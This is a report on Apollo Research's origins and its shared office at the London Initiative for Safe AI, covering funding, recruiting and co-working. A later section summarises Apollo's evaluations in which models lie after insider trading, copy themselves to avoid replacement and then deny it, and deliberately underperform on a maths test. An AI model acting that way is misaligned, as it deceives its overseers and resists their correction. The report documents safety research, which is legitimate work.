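# Apollo Research at the London Initiative for Safe AI

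## How Apollo Research and LISA began and came to share an office in 2023

Apollo Research is an AI safety organisation that tests whether AI models deceive the people who build and use them. Marius Hobbhahn and a small group of researchers launched it in London in May 2023. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a charity whose main project is a shared London office for AI safety researchers, young organisations and training programmes. The office opened in September 2023, and Apollo was one of its early residents.

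Apollo Research and LISA started within months of each other, which makes them a useful case for studying how a shared office affects a research field. A shared office can give a new organisation colleagues, recruits and practical support such as ordering lunch. A successful tenant can in turn attract other tenants, visitors and funders. Apollo Research has since advised governments and built a tool for monitoring AI agents. It is hard to tell how much LISA contributed to this, because most of the testimony comes from the two organisations, and both were seeking funding when they gave it.

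### Apollo's plan of May 2023

*Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan on 30 May 2023, a day after Apollo Research (2023) put a shorter version on its own site. The seven people who signed it were Hobbhahn, Beren Millidge (the "beren" of the byline), Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer. An eighth starting member, Chris Akin, ran operations. Millidge soon left on good terms for another opportunity. Hobbhahn became chief executive. He had done a doctorate in machine learning between 2020 and 2023, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*.

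The plan concerned one danger, which Apollo called deception. A deceptive model seems to share its developers' aims but has different ones, and hides this from the people overseeing it. Researchers now more often call this scheming, meaning that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Apollo has also adopted the term, and its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes the organization's agenda as the "Science of Scheming".

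Half of the 2023 plan was evaluations, or evals, which are tests designed to measure what a model can do or tends to do. In *A starter guide for Evals*, Hobbhahn compares them to testing in a pandemic, because they improve decisions but are not sufficient on their own. Apollo proposed to break deception into component abilities, write tests for each, and also measure deception as a whole. The components included having goals, reasoning about how to reach them, and situational awareness, which is roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances.

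Some people worried that a group studying dangerous abilities might accidentally create a deceptive model or publish a recipe for one. Apollo Research called the concern plausible and replied that testing the parts separately also reduced this risk, because narrower abilities are safer to test. It compared this to finding out that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but cannot build one. It did not rule out testing for deception directly, in controlled settings, if that came to seem worth the risk.

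The other half was interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Hobbhahn told the British magazine Prospect that this meant understanding "what the hell is going on inside of AI". He likened behavioural testing to psychology, since it involves watching what the model does and inferring the rest.

Apollo wanted to work on both behavioural evaluations and interpretability because a model that hides its goals has a reason to pass behavioural tests. Apollo expected that sufficiently capable models would be able to fool every such test, so evaluators would need some access to the models' internals. But it also judged that nobody could yet use interpretability effectively on the most advanced models, so it pursued the two separately and planned to combine them later in a single set of tests. By August 2023 Apollo had a small team for each. Balesni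 and Scheurer worked on evaluations, with advice from Hobbhahn, and Bushnaq and Braun worked on interpretability, with advice from Sharkey.

The interpretability researchers were pursuing two approaches. One was a new method that they described only vaguely in public. The other tried to solve the problem of superposition, the tendency of a neural network to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Early experiments looked promising, though Apollo acknowledged that it could not yet tell whether the techniques would work on larger models.

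Apollo planned to use this work to audit the leading AI companies from outside and to advise lawmakers on technical matters. It promised that if its tools proved inadequate, it would say so publicly and argue against deploying potentially dangerous models. At least one other organisation, ARC Evals (now METR), already worked in the field, testing models for a wide range of abilities such as self-replication and acquiring resources. Apollo described its own approach as narrower and deeper, and considered the two complementary.

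Rethink Priorities, a research charity, was Apollo's fiscal sponsor, meaning that it gave Apollo a legal home and received and administered funds on its behalf. Apollo planned to leave this arrangement after six to twelve months and was considering becoming either a non-profit or a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legally stated public purpose. It preferred philanthropic or public funding to income from audits, because selling audits could create financial interests that conflicted with safety.

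At launch, Apollo said it had enough funding to begin but was $1.4 million short for its first year. It first estimated that it could use an extra $4–6 million in total, then raised the estimate to $7–10 million on 4 June. That same month, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,535,480 for startup costs, with a focus on interpretability and detecting whether models are deceptive (grant page, *Apollo Research*, 2023).

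The sum is close to the stated gap, but Apollo was still short of money. In comments on Manifund's *Apollo Research* page, where it was asking individual donors for more, Apollo listed about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from everyone else. This would fund the existing team for roughly a year, but not the hires Apollo wanted. The Open Philanthropy grant may therefore have been the "starter funding" mentioned in the May announcement, with the $1.4 million needed on top. Apollo budgeted about $200,000 per person per year, including office costs.

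### From a MATS workspace to LISA

The office that became LISA is older than Apollo. It began as the London operation of MATS, a programme that gives new AI safety researchers talks, workshops and a mentor. MATS ran mainly in Berkeley, California, and was then called SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. In October 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $457,380 to Conjecture, a London AI company, for office space and operations support so that a cohort from Berkeley could continue its work in London. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture* (2023) page lists another $245,000 in April 2023 for the London extension of the third cohort. Conjecture also received $223,569 from Open Philanthropy for ARENA, which Fox describes as a four-to-five-week machine-learning bootcamp focused on AI safety.

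By spring 2023 the London extension had a workspace in Moorgate, in the City of London. Hoagy Cunningham, then an independent researcher who had been working alone in the British Library, joined it in about April. In LISA's *Testimonials Individual Researchers* he calls the office "the previous version of LISA". He also says that an email to a researcher named Beren, presumably Millidge, led him to Lee Sharkey, who gave him a line of research on superposition and became his MATS mentor. Two of the people who signed Apollo's launch plan therefore already had ties to the researchers around the Moorgate office, although Cunningham does not say that either of them worked there.

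Several programmes used the space at once. Callum McDougall of ARENA writes in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* that the course's second iteration ran in the same offices as the MATS extension and "other alignment orgs". ARENA's impact report on that iteration came out on 26 September 2023, so the programmes must have been sharing offices by the month LISA officially opened, if not earlier. Rusheb Shah, who later worked at Apollo, remembers attending ARENA at "the LISA office in moorgate". LISA collected these testimonials to show its value, and people in them use its name for a period before it formally existed, but they agree with one another and with the grant records about who worked where.

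LISA's legal entity dates from 19 June 2023, three weeks after Apollo's launch. Endole's *Safe Ai London Ltd* page lists Ryan Kidd, Michal Brzozowski, James Fox and Christian Smith among the company's past and present officers. Kidd was also co-director of MATS, a fairly direct link between MATS and LISA. LISA's public announcement named the same four as its team, together with Joe Murray and Nina Wolff-Ingham, and credited everyone on the team and the advisory board with a significant part in the founding. Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, sat on that board, so by LISA's account he helped to create the office where Apollo became a tenant.

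LISA operated as a company limited by guarantee, a common form for British non-profits, but was not a charity for its first sixteen months. The company changed its name on 24 October 2023. The Charity Commission's entry for *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* says it was registered as a charity on 14 January 2025.

LISA opened in September 2023 and relied on word of mouth until it announced itself in February 2024. In the announcement, it gave several reasons for choosing London. The main AI companies all had offices there, which LISA believed was true of no other city outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Many capable researchers and engineers could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners or family. The British government had held the first AI safety summit and set up an AI Safety Institute, and its officials worked within half an hour of the researchers. London was also easy to reach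 for visitors from Europe and the United States.

These arguments come from a fundraising document, and some fit the founding better than others. The summit and the launch of the government's institute both came in November 2023, two months after LISA opened. They are good reasons for LISA to have stayed and expanded, but they cannot have counted for much when it started. The visa argument applies to an earlier period, because LISA linked the regular MATS cohorts in London to immigration rules that were easier than the American ones, and those cohorts had been filling a London office since before LISA existed.

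LISA offered residents desks they could use at any hour, meeting rooms, phone booths, lunches and dinners, and help with immigration, accommodation and operations. Members could also attend talks, and early speakers included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Long-term residents paid rates that depended on their circumstances, and some short-term visitors paid nothing. LISA said that money should never keep a leading researcher out, but an anonymous MATS scholar wrote in a testimonial published by LISA that the high fees deterred many people and limited what the space could become.

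In the fuller version of the announcement, LISA argued that new AI safety organisations struggle to find co-founders and early hires without a large network, and lose research time to legal and administrative work. It added that they cannot discuss sensitive research freely in an ordinary office and are too small to attract speakers or attention. Apollo had overcome some of these obstacles before LISA opened. Many of its founders had already worked together, and Rethink Priorities handled its legal affairs, a service that LISA still listed as "upcoming" in 2024. LISA could add a suitable office and a wider circle of researchers.

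That circle came largely from the training programmes. Besides MATS and ARENA, LISA housed LASR Labs, a London programme in which small teams write an AI safety paper under a supervisor. Other residents included Leap Labs, an interpretability company, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

### Where Apollo sat

Apollo was almost certainly in LISA's building by October 2023. The best independent evidence comes from Prospect, whose reporter met Hobbhahn shortly before the November summit in a co-working space in Whitechapel, east London, and described it as the home of Apollo and several other AI safety teams. The article does not mention LISA, but LISA's company had its registered office at Techspace, 38–40 Commercial Road, also in Whitechapel, until 27 March 2024. Endole's data do not show when the company first used that address. However, LISA counted Apollo among its residents,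 and it is very unlikely that Whitechapel had a second co-working space full of AI safety teams.

An early job advertisement, which survives as an undated repost on a recruitment site, is consistent with this account. In it, Apollo Research told applicants that its London office shared a building with the "London AI safety hub (ex SERI MATS office)". The wording probably dates from the second half of 2023, because much of the text matches Apollo's hiring post of August that year and Hobbhahn used nearly the same name for the hub in an essay of 21 September, *There should be more AI safety orgs*. In the essay, he recommended SERI MATS and the "London AIS hub" as places where people could try out a new organisation with little commitment and plenty of support. He wrote in a personal capacity and admitted to bias, having just founded an organisation himself.

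If "ex SERI MATS office" refers to the community, the hub was the old Moorgate group under a new name, and the building could be the one in Whitechapel. If it refers to the rooms, Apollo was in Moorgate when it wrote the advertisement and moved afterwards. The first reading needs fewer assumptions, but the second would help explain where Apollo's staff worked between the launch in May and the opening in September, which the record does not show. Apollo may have been one of McDougall's "other alignment orgs" in Moorgate that summer, though he does not list them. The gap in the record affects few people, since Apollo had fewer than ten staff at the time and wanted its first recruits to start between September and November, around when LISA opened.

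The terms on which Apollo occupied its space are also unclear. LISA wrote of hosting Apollo, and Hobbhahn wrote in his testimonial for the office that Apollo intended to "stay a part of LISA" even if the location changed. But Apollo described itself to job applicants as LISA's neighbour in the same building, and in a later advertisement, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, it still described the building as "shared with" LISA's offices. The two descriptions are compatible if Apollo had its own rooms and used LISA's kitchen, talks and staff.

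## What the shared office did for Apollo, 2023 to 2024

In a testimonial that LISA used in its fundraising, Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn, wrote that Apollo had "substantially benefited" from the office. He gave most weight to the people LISA hosted. Apollo's staff spoke with them over lunch and dinner and heard some good talks, which led to "multiple research collaborations". LISA also saved Apollo time by organising food and some of the office equipment.

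Hobbhahn did not name any of the collaborations, but other tenants gave specific examples. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs wrote that her first full-time research hire was an ARENA graduate she had met in the office. Will Saunter of BlueDot Impact found extra facilitators there at the last minute for workshops with the British government. Hobbhahn also sat on LISA's advisory board, so it helps to compare his praise with what Apollo wrote when it was not promoting the office.

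*The First Year Of Apollo Research* (Apollo Research, 2024), published around Apollo's first anniversary at the end of May, reviews its progress without mentioning LISA. That may mean little, since Apollo was using the review to appeal for money and had more reason to describe its research than its office. The review lists several collaborations, and one of them could have come from the office, though neither organisation says so. Apollo was helping Owain Evans's research group build a benchmark of situational awareness, and LISA counted a paper on measuring situational awareness among the recent work of authors based mainly at its office.

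### LISA's four barriers and Apollo's first year

In its public announcement, LISA named four barriers that new AI safety organisations face: weak networks, legal and administrative work, unsuitable offices and a lack of recognition. Apollo was the kind of organisation LISA had in mind, but it faced some of these barriers more than others.

Networks mattered least at the start, because Apollo began with what Hobbhahn and colleagues called an unusually large team, many of whom already knew one another. Apollo still needed more staff, and grew from 7 to 15 full-time equivalents in about eight months. Counting back from May 2024, that growth began around the time LISA opened. But Apollo had already planned for recruits to start that autumn, and it blamed its hiring difficulties on money. It could not match the salaries some candidates expected or make firm offers quickly enough, and some of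 them took jobs in industry.

The office may also have helped with this growth by providing space. When an organisation doubles in size, a shared building can often supply the extra desks without a new lease. New employees were typically ready to contribute to core projects within one or two weeks, which Apollo attributed to its own onboarding processes.

Apart from catering and equipment, LISA saved Apollo little legal or administrative work, because Apollo already had a fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities. Apollo stayed with Rethink Priorities much longer than planned and announced its departure only in January 2026 (Apollo Research, 2026).

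The working environment is the barrier that best fits Hobbhahn's testimonial. LISA argued that ordinary offices lack privacy, and that researchers there struggle to find someone who can help install a machine-learning package or spend ten minutes criticizing their latest idea. It said that no other office in London hosted only AI safety professionals.

Apollo's review suggests that unofficial advice, such as lunchtime conversation at the office, could not replace official advisers. During its first nine months, Apollo regularly consulted experts unofficially but had no official advisers. It later called this a mistake because clearly defined roles would have brought better and more detailed feedback. By April 2024 it had three advisers whom it met regularly: Evans, Tom McGrath and Daniel Kokotajlo.

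Apollo earned most of its early recognition with its own research, above all a demonstration of AI deception at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. But LISA's talks probably gave Apollo's staff easier access to well-known researchers than a team of seven could have arranged alone.

Apollo's other large problem was fundraising, which was not on LISA's list. Apollo's leaders spent a significant part of their time on it, much more than they had expected, and did less research as a result. By May 2024 Apollo had received money from seven philanthropic sources and won two commercial contracts. LISA was in no position to help, since it was itself seeking grants from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which had also supported Apollo.

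### A paper that both organisations count

The office's contribution is hard to separate from other influences, as one paper shows. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) addresses superposition, the problem that Apollo's interpretability team was also working on. Apollo lists it among the papers that Lee Sharkey supervised with MATS scholars, while LISA lists it among papers "featuring authors primarily working from the LISA offices".

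A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite the internal state of a larger one in more readable terms. At a given layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called an activation vector. If x is that vector, the autoencoder computes a second list, c, and then uses it to rebuild the original:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

M is a matrix, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each row of M is a direction in the model's activation space, and researchers hope that it corresponds to a single concept, or feature. Each entry of c gives the strength of one feature in the current text. M usually has more rows than x has entries, which leaves room for more features than neurons. Training adjusts M and b to minimise:

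‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term measures how much the rebuilt vector x̂ differs from the original. The second adds up the strengths of all the active features, and this penalty teaches the autoencoder to leave most of them at zero. The number α scales the penalty. A high α gives a simpler description that omits more of what the model represented.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the method mainly on small models such as Pythia-70M. To check whether the features made sense, they showed GPT-4 pieces of text on which a feature was strongly active and asked it to explain the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the feature's activity on other text, and the feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. The learned features scored higher than those from alternative methods. One feature was active inside parentheses and made the model more likely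 to produce a closing parenthesis. The researchers could trace which features in earlier layers activated it.

But the description was incomplete. When the researchers replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the rebuilt versions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

The paper appeared in September 2023, the month LISA opened, so most of the work must have come earlier. Its reference list includes web pages that the researchers consulted in May and August. Cunningham was working in Moorgate by then, so LISA's claim is reasonable if it includes the office's predecessor. However, an email had led him to Sharkey, not a chance meeting at work. The idea also predates the collaboration. Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who all later signed Apollo's launch plan, had published an interim report on the method in December 2022,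 which Cunningham and colleagues credit as their motivation. In their acknowledgements, they thank MATS, several funders and a provider of computing power, but not LISA.

The office seems to have been more useful to the paper's readers. Joseph Miller, an engineer at the research organisation FAR AI, told LISA that he had "very useful conversations about auto-encoders" with Cunningham while visiting.

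Apollo continued this research with another MATS scholar, Jordan Taylor of the University of Queensland. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) argued that standard sparse autoencoders had the wrong goal. These autoencoders learn to reproduce activations accurately, including parts that barely affect what the model does, so they may reveal more about the training text than about the model's computation. Braun and colleagues instead inserted the rebuilt activations into the model, ran the remaining layers and penalised changes in the final output. Cunningham and colleagues had suggested a similar approach as a next step.

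On GPT-2 small, a version of the new method that also tried to preserve the activations in later layers used about 37 features at a time, compared with 69 for a standard autoencoder that reduced the model's performance slightly more. The new methods took two to three and a half times as long to train. The work was certainly a collaboration between Apollo and a MATS scholar, but Taylor may not have worked in London, and the acknowledgements again do not mention LISA.

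Sparse autoencoders became popular, though researchers now treat them with more caution. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies and recommended the autoencoders mainly for open-ended discovery. It advised starting with simpler methods when the target is already known.

### Six months of private research

Sharkey's work with MATS scholars was public, but Apollo kept its own interpretability research private for the first six months. It feared that publishing would help others build more capable AI, a risk it had raised at its launch. In its review, Apollo admitted that the lack of outside feedback had been a bigger drawback than it expected. It was still unsure whether keeping the research private had been wrong given what it knew at the time, but it expected to be more open in future and to invite comments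 earlier.

If the six months ran from Apollo's launch, they ended in about late November 2023 and overlapped with LISA's first two or three months. Sharing an office with interpretability researchers is much less useful to a team that will not describe its project to them. LISA promoted its office as a safe place for sensitive conversations, so Apollo may have made exceptions for neighbours it trusted, but Apollo's review mentions none.

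During this period Apollo was trying to build an interpretability framework and method from scratch in about nine months. The method, the Local Interaction Basis, was meant to find features that matter to a network's computation and interact with only a few others. Apollo published it in 2024 with mostly negative results, but still considered the theory useful. Apollo concluded that the project had been too broad to check piece by piece, and that it had moved to large models before it was confident about toy ones.

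Apollo treats the secrecy and the overambition as separate mistakes. They probably made each other worse, because a team that cannot easily test the parts of its method needs outside critics more. An experienced neighbour in the office might well have asked why the method was moving to large models so soon. The sparse autoencoder work had outside collaborators and went better, but it also started several months earlier and had a simpler goal, so the comparison is only suggestive.

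### Recruits and supervisors

Apollo recruited some of its staff from the training programmes around the office. Callum McDougall of ARENA wrote that several participants in the course's second iteration went on to work at alignment organisations, including Apollo. Rusheb Shah also moved from ARENA to Apollo. Henry Sleight of MATS reported, without naming the organisation, that one scholar from a later cohort accepted a job at a LISA member organisation.

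In a 2026 recruitment post, LASR Labs said that 90% of its past participants had gone on to work in AI safety or security, and named Apollo among their employers. It did not say how many had joined Apollo or when, so the post cannot show how much the programme contributed to Apollo in 2023 and 2024.

Apollo's staff also supervised research in these programmes. Besides the sparse autoencoder paper, Sharkey supervised work by MATS scholars on three other problems. Benjamin Wright worked on sparse autoencoders' tendency to underestimate how strongly a feature is active; Chris Mathwin and Dennis Akar worked on superposition in attention heads; and Ellena Reid worked on the internals of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Felix Hofstätter of Apollo has supervised a LASR team. Supervising lets a small organisation produce research it could not staff by itself and see how potential recruits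 work over several months.

The building's own contribution is harder to identify. People who complete ARENA, MATS or LASR want jobs in AI safety, and many would have applied to Apollo wherever it was. The clearest example of the building itself making a difference is Rumbelow's account of meeting her first research hire in the office, but that concerns Leap Labs. Apollo has published neither a comparable account nor the number of its employees who came through the programmes.

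### What a desk cost

Apollo's rent is not public, but LISA's budget gives a rough idea of what Apollo's space cost to provide. In its Manifund appeal, LISA estimated that wages for its staff and minimal office functions would cost $1.22 million a year for an office with room for 120 researchers. That is about $10,000 per place, or roughly $150,000 a year for the 15 people Apollo employed by May 2024.

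The true cost could be higher. LISA's next budget tier, which added subsidised space for individuals and new organisations, came to $2.28 million, or $19,000 for each of the 120 places. LISA may therefore have expected members to pay much of the rent under the cheaper tier. Its rates varied, so neither figure shows what Apollo paid.

Even the higher estimate is small compared with the cost of research staff. In *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, Apollo Research estimated that one technical employee would cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including benefits, visa sponsorship and computing. On LISA's basic estimate, a year of desks for all of Apollo cost about as much as one employee at the low end of that range. A desk would pay for itself if it made a $200,000 researcher 5% more productive on the basic estimate, or about 10% on the higher one.

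Apollo would have needed an office anyway, so choosing LISA may have added almost nothing to its costs. Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants covered part of the office's real cost by funding LISA's first six months, so Open Philanthropy was supporting both Apollo and the office.

### Evidence from another shared building

Hobbhahn's belief that useful things come from sitting near other people has some support from research. Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, studied 251 start-ups in one of the largest technology co-working spaces in the United States between August 2014 and January 2017. It is usually hard to tell whether neighbours influence each other or chose to sit together because they were already alike. In this building, managers filled empty offices from a waiting list, so the start-ups had little control over who sat next to them. Roche and colleagues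 found that neighbouring pairs were no more alike than distant ones.

The researchers measured influence through the software behind each start-up's website, such as analytics or error-tracking tools. If one company adopted a tool that another in the building already used, they counted it as a possible case of learning. A start-up was 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt at least one of another's tools if the two were within 20 metres of each other. Beyond 20 metres, start-ups on the same floor were no more likely to do so than those on different floors.

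Pairs 21 to 30 metres apart also influenced each other if the walk between them passed through a shared kitchen or similar common area. NBER's *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment* (2022), a summary of an earlier version of the study, shows an increase of more than four percentage points for these pairs.

Roche and colleagues also used check-in records from a weekly lunch that drew about 250 people. Close neighbours were more likely to attend the same lunches, and the lunches spread tools most between dissimilar companies. This supports Hobbhahn's emphasis on meals. It also suggests that Apollo could have benefited from LISA's kitchen even with separate rooms, provided they were close enough.

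Being close raised the chance of adoption by 3.7 points for start-ups in different markets, but by less than half as much for similar companies. That is less encouraging for LISA, where nearly all the members worked on AI safety and many on interpretability. People with such similar interests tend to find each other anyway, as Cunningham and Sharkey did by email. On this evidence, Apollo had more to gain from sitting near BlueDot's teachers or a visiting civil servant than near another interpretability team.

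The study is a limited guide to Apollo. It covers one building, and choosing a web tool is a much smaller decision than choosing a research direction. It also compares near neighbours with distant ones in the same building, so it cannot show how a company would have done in its own office.

Roche and colleagues also studied a larger outcome, fundraising, and found that start-ups that attended the lunches and had a moderately diverse set of neighbours were the most likely to raise a seed round or more than $1 million. This is weaker evidence, because companies chose whether to attend, and the more energetic ones may have been better at both socialising and fundraising. The shared office cannot explain Apollo's first large grant, which Open Philanthropy awarded three months before LISA opened.

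## What Apollo's presence did for LISA's standing, 2023 to 2025

LISA also stood to gain from having Apollo in the building. Shopping malls depend on a similar effect, in which a department store draws crowds that benefit the smaller shops around it. In *The anchor tenant hypothesis* (2003), the economists Ajay Agrawal and Iain Cockburn applied this idea to research, with the anchor being a large local company that does extensive research and development. They compared academic papers and patents from North American cities in fields such as medical imaging, and found a stronger link between university and industrial research where such a company was present.

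In this report, an anchor organisation is a tenant whose presence helps a shared site attract other tenants, visitors and funders. LISA uses the terms "members" and "residents". Apollo was an odd anchor because it was so small. Even after its first year of growth, it would have filled only about an eighth of the office that LISA was budgeting for. The training programmes probably brought more people to the site than Apollo did, and Apollo's contribution, if it made one, was its reputation.

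### The work that made Apollo's name

Apollo first drew wide attention at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Members of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce presented an Apollo experiment there, according to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*. In the experiment, an AI system traded on inside information and then lied about it.

Hogg (2023), in *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users*, described how Apollo had OpenAI's GPT-4 play Alpha, an automated trader for a fictional company called WhiteStone. A user told Alpha that the company had been struggling for several quarters, then passed on news of an unannounced merger and warned that WhiteStone's managers would not want Alpha to trade on it. Alpha at first judged the trade too risky. The user wrote again to say that the announcement was hours away, that a downturn could finish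 the company and that "We're all counting on you". Alpha then decided that doing nothing was the greater risk and made the trade. In a separate chat, it falsely told its manager, Amy, that it had relied on market information and internal discussion, and it lied again when she questioned it directly.

The trading was simulated. Apollo's researchers said that GPT-4 behaved this way consistently in repeated tests, but Hobbhahn told the BBC that his team had needed to look for a scenario that produced the behaviour, which he found "a little bit soothing". He described the behaviour as more of an accident than a plot.

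Apollo published its second well-known result on 5 December 2024, in a paper on OpenAI's o1 and five other leading models that came out at the same time as OpenAI's own safety report. Apollo had worked with OpenAI to test o1, which reasons at length before it answers, ahead of its public release. The paper dealt with "in-context" scheming. The researchers gave the model a goal in its instructions, rather than training a hidden one into it, and files it read during the task then showed that its developers wanted something else.

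TIME's *New Tests Reveal AI Capacity for Deception* describes a scenario in which Apollo told Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to advance renewable energy worldwide and added that nothing else mattered. Claude then read that its fictional owner wanted to protect profits from existing energy infrastructure and planned to replace Claude with a new model. It decided to copy itself over its replacement and did so, although the files it copied were not really its own. When humans confronted it, it said it was not sure how that could have happened.

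Apollo ran these tests hundreds of times per model, and the models deceived in only a minority of runs. In the renewable energy scenario, they copied themselves between 0.3% and 10% of the time, depending on the model. Some models also deceived in about 1% of cases when they weren't told that nothing else mattered. Of the models, o1 schemed most consistently and confessed least often under questioning, about 20% of the time, compared with over 80% for Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

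Apollo also tested for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. It asked models to do their best on a simple maths test, but left a file showing that a score above 50% would lead developers to remove the models' mathematical abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% when it had reason to do well and 34% when it had reason to fail.

Hobbhahn wrote that Apollo did not claim the scenarios were realistic. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, told TIME that such results are often fragile and that small changes in wording can alter them. Stuart Russell, who had spoken at LISA, was more impressed and called them the closest he had seen to "a smoking gun". Apollo has since evaluated newer models. In July 2026 it reported, on its *Scheming research* page, no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming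 than the comparison models.

The results gave Apollo a standing unusual for an organisation of its size. Its *18-month update* (2024) lists coverage in TIME, The Times and TechCrunch, an invitation to a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco, and partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But LISA got little of this publicity directly, as the BBC, Hogg, TIME and Apollo's update all left out the office. LISA had to tell potential members and funders about the connection to benefit from it.

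### How LISA used the connection

LISA named Apollo first when it listed its residents. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, listed them as Apollo, Leap Labs, the MATS extension, ARENA and BlueDot Impact, which is not alphabetical order. LISA also listed Apollo first among the small organisations in its strategy document. LISA may have been listing research organisations before training programmes, though that would not explain why Apollo came before Leap Labs. By early 2025 LISA was giving only two examples of resident organisations, Apollo and BlueDot Impact. Apollo was the only research organisation of the two, since BlueDot runs courses.

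Apollo also helped LISA answer funders who might reasonably ask whether London needed both LISA and UK AISI. Fox and colleagues called the worry a misconception. They wrote that UK AISI concentrated on evaluating the most advanced models, while LISA would be a place for fundamental research. They added that the two were complementary because LISA housed organisations like Apollo, "a partner of AISI". They also thought that having more institutes was good for AI safety and that having a choice was good for researchers.

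The first two parts of this reply do not fit together well. Apollo was best known for evaluating advanced models, the work that LISA said set UK AISI apart from LISA. Apollo's interpretability team would have been a better example of fundamental research.

The partnership is a stronger argument by itself, because it shows that the government wanted help from outside evaluators. Sources other than LISA also report it. The BBC named Apollo as a partner of the taskforce that became UK AISI, and Apollo reported in December 2024 that it had expanded the partnership. This is evidence that the government valued Apollo, but it does not show that Apollo needed LISA, since an evaluator with a government partnership could have rented rooms elsewhere in London.

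### Tenants who helped choose their neighbours

Hobbhahn's seat on LISA's advisory board gave Apollo some influence over who else joined the office. LISA said it relied on the board when selecting new members, and that it judged applicants on research competence, fit with LISA's mission and "cultural fit". Each of the five residents in the announcement had one seat on the board. The other seats were held by Henry Sleight of MATS, Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs, Jamie Bernardi of BlueDot Impact and Callum McDougall of ARENA.

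This made sense because it takes a specialist to judge whether an unusual interpretability project is promising, and LISA's own team was small. Tenants also have to live with a bad choice, so they have a reason to choose carefully. The board also helped LISA keep its tenants. Fox and colleagues wrote that they met it often to make sure that members felt heard and that LISA remained "the most attractive home for them". A well-known tenant can leave more easily than most, and a board seat is a simple way to give it a reason to stay.

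The disadvantage is that existing tenants may favour people like themselves. They may also hesitate to admit a competitor, since small AI safety organisations often compete for the same recruits and the same few funders. "Cultural fit" is vague enough to allow either. Roche and colleagues found that start-ups learned more from nearby companies in different markets, so even a well-meaning preference for similar neighbours could make the office less useful.

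As safeguards, LISA said it asked for references from MATS mentors, doctoral supervisors or employers where it could, and mainly admitted residents with a record of good research. It promised to support a wide range of research agendas, so that they would not all fail for the same reason, and to guard against groupthink. It also planned to review residents' impact regularly.

These measures screen out weak applicants better than they prevent conflicts of interest. A MATS mentor's reference comes from the same circle as much of the board, and reviewing current residents cannot help an applicant LISA rejected. Fox and colleagues described no rule requiring board members to step aside when a collaborator or competitor applied. There is no evidence that Hobbhahn or anyone else misused the position, and he was only one of five.

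LISA's later structure gave tenants less formal control. As a charity, it has trustees who are legally responsible for running it. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* page lists six as of 2026, including Ryan Kidd of MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR AI, but not Hobbhahn. The chief executive job that LISA advertised in 2025 included coordinating admissions.

### Grants, a larger office and a search for a chief executive

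LISA grew quickly while Apollo was making its name. Open Philanthropy supported it with four grants, worth about $3.4 million in total.

| Date | Grant | In dollars | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | $237,000 | $237,000 | General support |
| July 2024 | £563,600 | $739,105 | General support |
| March 2025 | £1,268,000 | $1,647,005 | General support |
| Undated, by the end of 2025 | £640,000 over two years | $821,248 | A London co-working space |

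Open Philanthropy gave much the same reason for each grant. It described LISA as "supporting and empowering the London AI safety community" for the first grant and repeated the phrase for the second, which Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2024) dates to July 2024. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025), which covers the third, adds that LISA provides infrastructure for AI safety initiatives. The co-working grant funded a space for "researchers and other professionals working on AI safety".

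Open Philanthropy did not mention Apollo in any of these descriptions, but they are only a few sentences long, so the omission means little. It filed the first grant under risks from advanced AI and the other three under "capacity building", its work aimed at bringing more people and organisations into a field. This suggests that it came to value LISA more for the community it supported than for any one tenant's research.

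The timing of the grants is weak evidence that Apollo helped. The first came in the month of the Bletchley summit, but funders usually take months to assess an application, so the summit probably came too late to influence it. The second was about three times as large as the first, though Apollo had no comparable success in the months before it. The third, the largest, came three months after the o1 results.

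Apollo may have had a clearer effect on the size of LISA's office. Fox and colleagues wrote that LISA wanted a larger one partly because its members' needs and ambitions were growing. Apollo, which was growing fast, was presumably one of the members they meant. In comments on the announcement, LISA said it would probably move to Old Street or Shoreditch within months. The area was close to the technology companies around King's Cross and had good rail links to Oxford, Cambridge and continental Europe.

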